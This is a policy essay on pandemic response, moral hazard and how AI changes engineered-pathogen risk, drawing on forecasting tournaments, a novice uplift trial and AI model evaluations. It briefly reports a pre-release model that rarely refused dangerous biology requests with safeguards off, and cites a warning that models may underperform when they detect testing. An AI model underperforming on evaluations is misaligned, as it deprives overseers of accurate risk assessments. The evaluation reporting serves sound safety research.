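People who buy insurance tend to take less care to prevent losses. Economists call this moral hazard, and McGuire, Pratt and Zeckhauser describe it as long established. A government with fast vaccines might likewise approve experiments it would otherwise have refused. Some of these approvals would be reasonable, because if an accident would kill fewer people, an experiment with the same benefit is easier to justify and its risk charge would be lower.

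Under existing rules, a new vaccine or treatment can lead to looser laboratory controls on the pathogen it works against. The US biosafety manual now recommends BSL-3 for the Central European type of tick-borne encephalitis virus, provided that all workers at risk have been vaccinated, according to ABSA's *Summary of Changes to the Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*. The GAO explains that officials must also consider whether vaccines and treatments exist when they decide which pathogens need a licence.

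This seems sensible for tick-borne encephalitis, which people catch mainly from ticks and not from one another. It would be riskier for an airborne virus, because a vaccinated worker might have an infection too mild to notice and pass it on to unvaccinated people. For such a virus, the containment level should depend on how well protected both the staff and the public are.

The government built more laboratories after 2001 because it felt threatened and wanted countermeasures, not because it felt safe, so the boom is weaker evidence of moral hazard than it first appears. It does show that spending on preparedness can directly increase the amount of dangerous work, and this effect may be larger than that of any carelessness a good response encourages.

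No published study seems to have measured whether scientists or funders take more risks when pandemic response improves. Individual scientists may not, since a national vaccine programme does little for a worker who falls ill on the first day of an outbreak. Better response is more likely to influence funders and regulators, because they weigh the harm to the whole population.

In the model, if the response averts 30 per cent of deaths, laboratory risk would have to rise from 0.2 to 1.14 per cent a year, almost sixfold, before expected deaths returned to 440,000. Moral hazard on that scale is hard to imagine. But if the response averted only 1 per cent of deaths, an 11 per cent rise in laboratory risk would cancel the benefit. The minister therefore has little reason to hold back a major response programme for fear of encouraging risky research, but should check whether a small research grant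 justified as preparedness adds more risk than it removes.

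## How engineered pathogens and AI change the balance

A deliberate attack differs from a natural outbreak or a laboratory accident because the attacker can study a country's defences first and look for ways around them. Artificial intelligence (AI) may also be increasing the number of people who could attempt such an attack.

### Why an attack differs from an accident

Laboratory rules work on people who want to keep their jobs and grants. Better training and inspection would make no difference to an attacker who works in secret and doesn't apply for funding or report spills. Biosecurity measures can still help if the attacker works in a legitimate laboratory or has to buy from a legitimate supplier.

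An attacker may release a pathogen in several places. If a health service has a 90 per cent chance of containing any single introduction of a virus, its chance of containing all of ten separate introductions is about 35 per cent (0.9¹⁰). The attacker may also choose a pathogen that existing vaccines and drugs do not stop. A response would then avert a smaller share of deaths than in a natural pandemic.

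According to a policy analysis described in ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker but mostly cannot stop a state programme. Other governments have to deter a state instead.

### Forecasts of engineered pandemics

No engineered pathogen is known to have caused a pandemic, so estimates of the risk depend on judgement. The best-known estimates come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, and 80 experts, 14 of them in biological risk. They made forecasts, argued over them in teams and revised them. Bridget Williams reports the results in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*

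| Median forecast | Superforecasters | Biological risk experts |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogen kills over 1% of humanity within five years, by 2030 | 0.25% | 1.22% |
| The same, by 2050 | 1.5% | 8% |
| The same, by 2100 | 4% | 10.25% |
| Non-engineered pathogen does so, by 2100 | 3.6% | 8.1% |
| Engineered pathogen kills at least 10% of humanity, by 2100 | 0.8% | 3% |
| Engineered pathogen causes human extinction, by 2100 | 0.01% | 1% |

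One per cent of humanity is about 80 million people, far more than COVID-19 killed. Both groups thought an engineered pathogen slightly more likely than a natural one to cause that many deaths by 2100. They disagreed most about extinction, which the experts thought 100 times more likely than the other group did.

Only seven biological risk experts answered the final survey, which produced the last two rows of the table. The organisers recruited some experts for their interest in existential risk, so the group may have been more worried than the field as a whole.

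The experts' answers are also hard to reconcile. The median expert gave an 8 per cent chance that an engineered pathogen would kill 80 million people by 2050, but expected no biological attack to kill even 100,000 by then. Accidents with engineered pathogens could explain part of the gap. Bridget Williams suggests that forecasters may not have connected their overall estimates with the specific ways a disaster could happen.

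Many participants doubted that anyone would want such a weapon, because nobody can aim a pandemic and a state or terrorist group has easier ways to kill its enemies. This argument is weaker for a group that wants to kill indiscriminately.

### How AI has affected the forecasts

A later survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked 46 experts and 22 leading forecasters about the risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI could match the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to solve problems in virology experiments. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025.

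If we take the experts' answers literally, their estimate should then have risen to 1.5 per cent. But a later panel of 77 people, considering almost the same event, still gave a median estimate of 0.3 per cent. Passing the test may have meant less than the first panel assumed, although the two panels differed in make-up.

The median expert on the first panel put the yearly risk at 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. That estimate fell to 0.4 per cent if developers kept their best models private and protected them against misuse, and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. By these estimates, the measures would remove almost 90 per cent of the added risk without any change to laboratory rules or vaccines. But some developers publish their models for anyone to download, and the American DNA rules of November 2026 do not cover every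 buyer.

### What tests of AI models show

The best evidence about practical skill comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to have access to leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to have only the internet. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus.

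Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed the core tasks. So few people finished that the trial cannot rule out a moderate benefit. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. People with AI also tended to get further before failing. But the models often gave wrong answers on one of the harder tasks, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

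The result surprised most forecasters. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that the 77-person panel had expected 27 per cent of the AI group to succeed. Virologists were the least accurate, with a median prediction of 40 per cent, while the median for superforecasters was 16 per cent. Among those who answered a second survey after learning the result, the median estimated chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent.

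AI helps novices much more with computer-based tasks than with laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tests as those without it. But an attacker also needs manual skill, equipment, materials and time. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) similarly argues that the risk depends on the user's expertise, intent and laboratory access, as well as on the AI's capabilities.

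The laboratory trial may also understate the present danger, because it used models from mid-2025 and its participants were novices. A trained biologist would ask better questions and notice more of the mistakes, but there seems to be no published laboratory trial of how much AI helps trained biologists. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported five cases in which scientists had used its Claude chatbot for research that could have supported biological weapons, according to Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*. The cases do not establish that anyone was planning an attack, since such research can also have a peaceful purpose, but they do suggest that studying only novices is a mistake.

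SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives OpenAI's latest flagship model a score of about 61 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 21.6 per cent for human experts. The model scored about three points higher than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on that test but lower on two other biology tests, so SecureBio found no step change in ability. Because the scores exclude questions that the model refused to answer, they measure its knowledge of the subject, not how much help a member of the public could get from it.

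SecureBio also found that an early version with some of its safeguards switched off rarely refused one type of dangerous request. In response, OpenAI supplied a version that always refused. Versions with full safeguards had refused throughout.

OpenAI has treated its recent models, including those in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), as "High" capability in biology, a level defined as being able to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI applied the label to its earlier ChatGPT agent as a precaution, saying it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this. The label therefore justifies strong safeguards but does not prove that novices can now make weapons.

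Low scores are not conclusive either. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) warns that a model may do worse if it detects that it is being tested, and finds no single biological test that can establish the level of risk. Governments would learn more from repeating the laboratory trial with current models and including trained biologists than from another written test. If the trial showed that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, the forecasters on the 77-person panel would raise their median estimate of the chance of a major outbreak to 0.7 per cent.

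### Clancy's model of science and its dangers

In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2024), the economist Matt Clancy asks whether faster science is still worthwhile if it also helps people engineer pandemics. The model compares a world where science continues with one where it pauses for a year. With the pause, a "time of perils", when small groups can make dangerous new viruses, starts a year later, but later generations are slightly poorer and less healthy.

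A simplified version considers a child and a grandchild, each with a lifetime worth U. Let d be the extra chance of dying in an engineered pandemic in each year of the time of perils. An extra year of danger threatens both lives, so it costs 2dU. The benefits of science arrive slowly, so only the grandchild gains. Higher income raises the value of the grandchild's life by a fraction x, and better health raises it by y. Science is worthwhile if:

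2dU < (x + y)U, or d < (x + y) / 2

Clancy estimates x at 0.125 per cent and y at 0.261 per cent, so the break-even value of d is about 0.19 per cent a year. In the full model, which allows for population growth and a 74-year average delay before research benefits people around the world, the break-even value is 0.13 to 0.15 per cent.

The estimates of d come from the 2022 tournament. The superforecasters' answers imply 0.0021 per cent a year and the experts' 0.0385 per cent, or about 170,000 and 3.1 million extra expected deaths a year in a world of 8 billion people. The experts' figure is higher than the 2.5 million expected deaths from natural pandemics, but both groups' estimates are well below the break-even value. Science is therefore worthwhile on either group's forecasts if the only harm is deaths in pandemics that humanity survives. In Clancy's preferred estimate, a dollar spent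 on science does about 60 times as much good as giving it to someone who earns $50,000 a year.

The possibility of extinction changes the result, because extinction would also destroy everything people might have enjoyed later. The table shows how much the future would have to be worth for a pause in science to be the better choice. The unit is one year of life for everyone alive today, at today's living standards.

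| Forecasts used | Yearly extinction risk in the time of perils | Value of the future above which a pause is better |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.00016% | About 20,000 to 100,000 years |
| Biological risk experts | 0.0229% | About 100 to 500 years |

Whether to pause science depends mainly on whose forecasts one believes. Someone who expects humanity to flourish for another thousand years would pause it if they believed the experts' forecasts, but not if they believed the superforecasters'.

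Clancy puts more trust in the superforecasters' estimates than in the experts'. Participants who best predicted other people's forecasts tended to give lower risk estimates, which may mean that they understood the arguments better. Participants who worried most about AI also gave higher estimates for unrelated disasters such as asteroid impacts, which suggests that they were generally pessimistic. In an earlier study, experts' middle estimates implied 2.75 biological attacks between 2013 and 2022, but there was apparently only one.

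The first reason is weak, because predicting what others believe is different from being right about pandemics. The last is based on very few attacks. The superforecasters' better predictions of the laboratory trial give Clancy some further support. But the tournament ended in 2022, and both experts and superforecasters have since underestimated how fast AI would improve at biology, so either group's estimate of d may be out of date.

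Clancy puts the chance that faster science is not worth the extinction risk at about 6 per cent. That figure is the product of three estimates: a 25 per cent chance that the experts are right, a 50 per cent chance that attackers still need new discoveries, and a 50 per cent chance that science cannot shorten the dangerous period by producing better defences. Clancy acknowledges that even a 6 per cent chance could decide the matter if the loss were large enough.

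The model's main limitation for the minister is that it covers the benefits of all science, while the danger comes from a small part of biology. Stopping a few experiments would lose very little of the benefit, so a favourable result for science in general does not justify any particular experiment. Clancy also treats gain-of-function research as a case whose risks may need special attention.

### The argument for more response

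If many people could make a dangerous pathogen outside regulated laboratories, rules for those laboratories would cover less of the risk. In *Deterrence by Resilience*, a 2026 report from Harvard's Belfer Center, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues argue that traditional ways of deterring attackers are increasingly insufficient. They want the United States to detect and contain outbreaks so well that an attacker would doubt an attack could succeed or bring any advantage.

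Their proposals include nationwide monitoring of wastewater and genetic material, better ways to trace a pathogen's origin, and the capacity to supply protective equipment, tests and treatments quickly. Protective equipment and clean indoor air are especially useful against an engineered airborne virus because they work even if no vaccine does.

Deterrence will not work on everyone. A government may give up a weapon that brings no advantage, but someone who wants to kill as many people as possible may attack anyway. Pandemic response would still save lives in that case.

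The earlier illustration covered only natural and laboratory pandemics. Including a 0.5 per cent yearly chance of an attack that kills 20 million people would add 100,000 expected deaths a year. That is less than a third of the total that the superforecasters' answers imply for engineered pandemics in Clancy's model. A response that averted 30 per cent of deaths in other pandemics but only 10 per cent in attacks would save 142,000 lives a year, compared with 132,000 when attacks are left out.

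Halving the risk of accidents would still save 20,000 lives without a response. If tighter control of research also prevented a fifth of attacks, it would save another 20,000. The threat of attack therefore strengthens the case for response a little. It could strengthen the case for controlling research much more, depending on how many attacks would need the results of new research.

### Which parts of a response AI can speed up

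AI may help defenders as well as attackers. The Belfer Center report predicts that AI will improve genomic monitoring and proposes a national institute that would combine AI with biological data to develop countermeasures faster.

AI could speed up vaccine design, but Moderna needed only two days for it in 2020. If AI had halved the 103 days that Pfizer and BioNTech spent on design, first tests and first batches, their vaccine would have been authorised after about 275 days instead of 326. Trials took most of the remaining time, and AI cannot make volunteers develop immunity faster or make delayed side effects appear sooner. Factories would still need ingredients, equipment and trained staff.

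AI could save more time before an outbreak, for example by helping scientists choose prototype vaccines or find immune markers that predict protection. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reports that OpenAI used 21 unpublished results from seven academics to test whether GPT-6.2 can predict which hypotheses an experiment will support. A model that did this well could spare researchers many unsuccessful experiments, but 21 results are too few to establish how reliable GPT-6.2 is.

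The Belfer Center also proposes ways to speed up the slower steps. Major hospitals would keep staff and contracts ready for trials, companies would commit manufacturing capacity to a national emergency reserve, and emergency funding for monitoring and testing would be released automatically. Automatic funding could reduce delays, but officials would still have to act on the warning, and better AI would not have made officials publish the COVID-19 genome sooner.

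### The argument for restraint at the source

Published research and data can help an attacker who could not have produced them, and if AI makes them easier to use, each dangerous publication becomes more harmful. In the earlier example of a published virus that 20,000 people could misuse, the lower estimate was 4,000 expected deaths a year. If AI raised the number of capable people to 200,000, and each was as likely to attack as before, that estimate would rise to 40,000.

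Controls on AI models may not be enough to prevent this. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* finds that safety methods for general chatbots transfer poorly to specialised biological models, which predict or design genes and proteins. Restricting the most dangerous data before developers train on them could therefore be more reliable than training a finished model to refuse harmful requests. The Belfer Center report recommends a federal office for biological data, tighter access to high-risk datasets, compulsory DNA screening and safety requirements for all laboratories, including those that customers operate remotely.

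Restraint achieves less if the necessary knowledge is already public, which Clancy considers about as likely as not. Some data that could help an attacker also help vaccine designers. In 1955 the mathematician John von Neumann argued that useful and harmful technology are too closely linked to separate, and that secrecy lasts perhaps five years. But even five years could help if countries used them to improve their defences. Restricting only the results most useful to an attacker would hinder vaccine research much less than restricting biological data in general.

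The US funding policy of July 2026 does not restrict most computer-based research. It allows scientists to design new biological agents on a computer unless the work involves an "entity of concern", according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*. The restrictions apply once a proposal includes plans to make or modify an agent that would meet the policy's definitions. The White House science office will convene a group from several agencies to monitor developments in AI and biology.

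This protects computer-based vaccine research, but it also lets a scientist publish a dangerous design without breaking the policy, and someone the policy does not cover could then try to make it. Screening DNA orders is one way to stop that person. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were among the signers of an open letter asking lawmakers to require screening and record-keeping for online orders of synthetic DNA. The rules issued that November do not meet that request.
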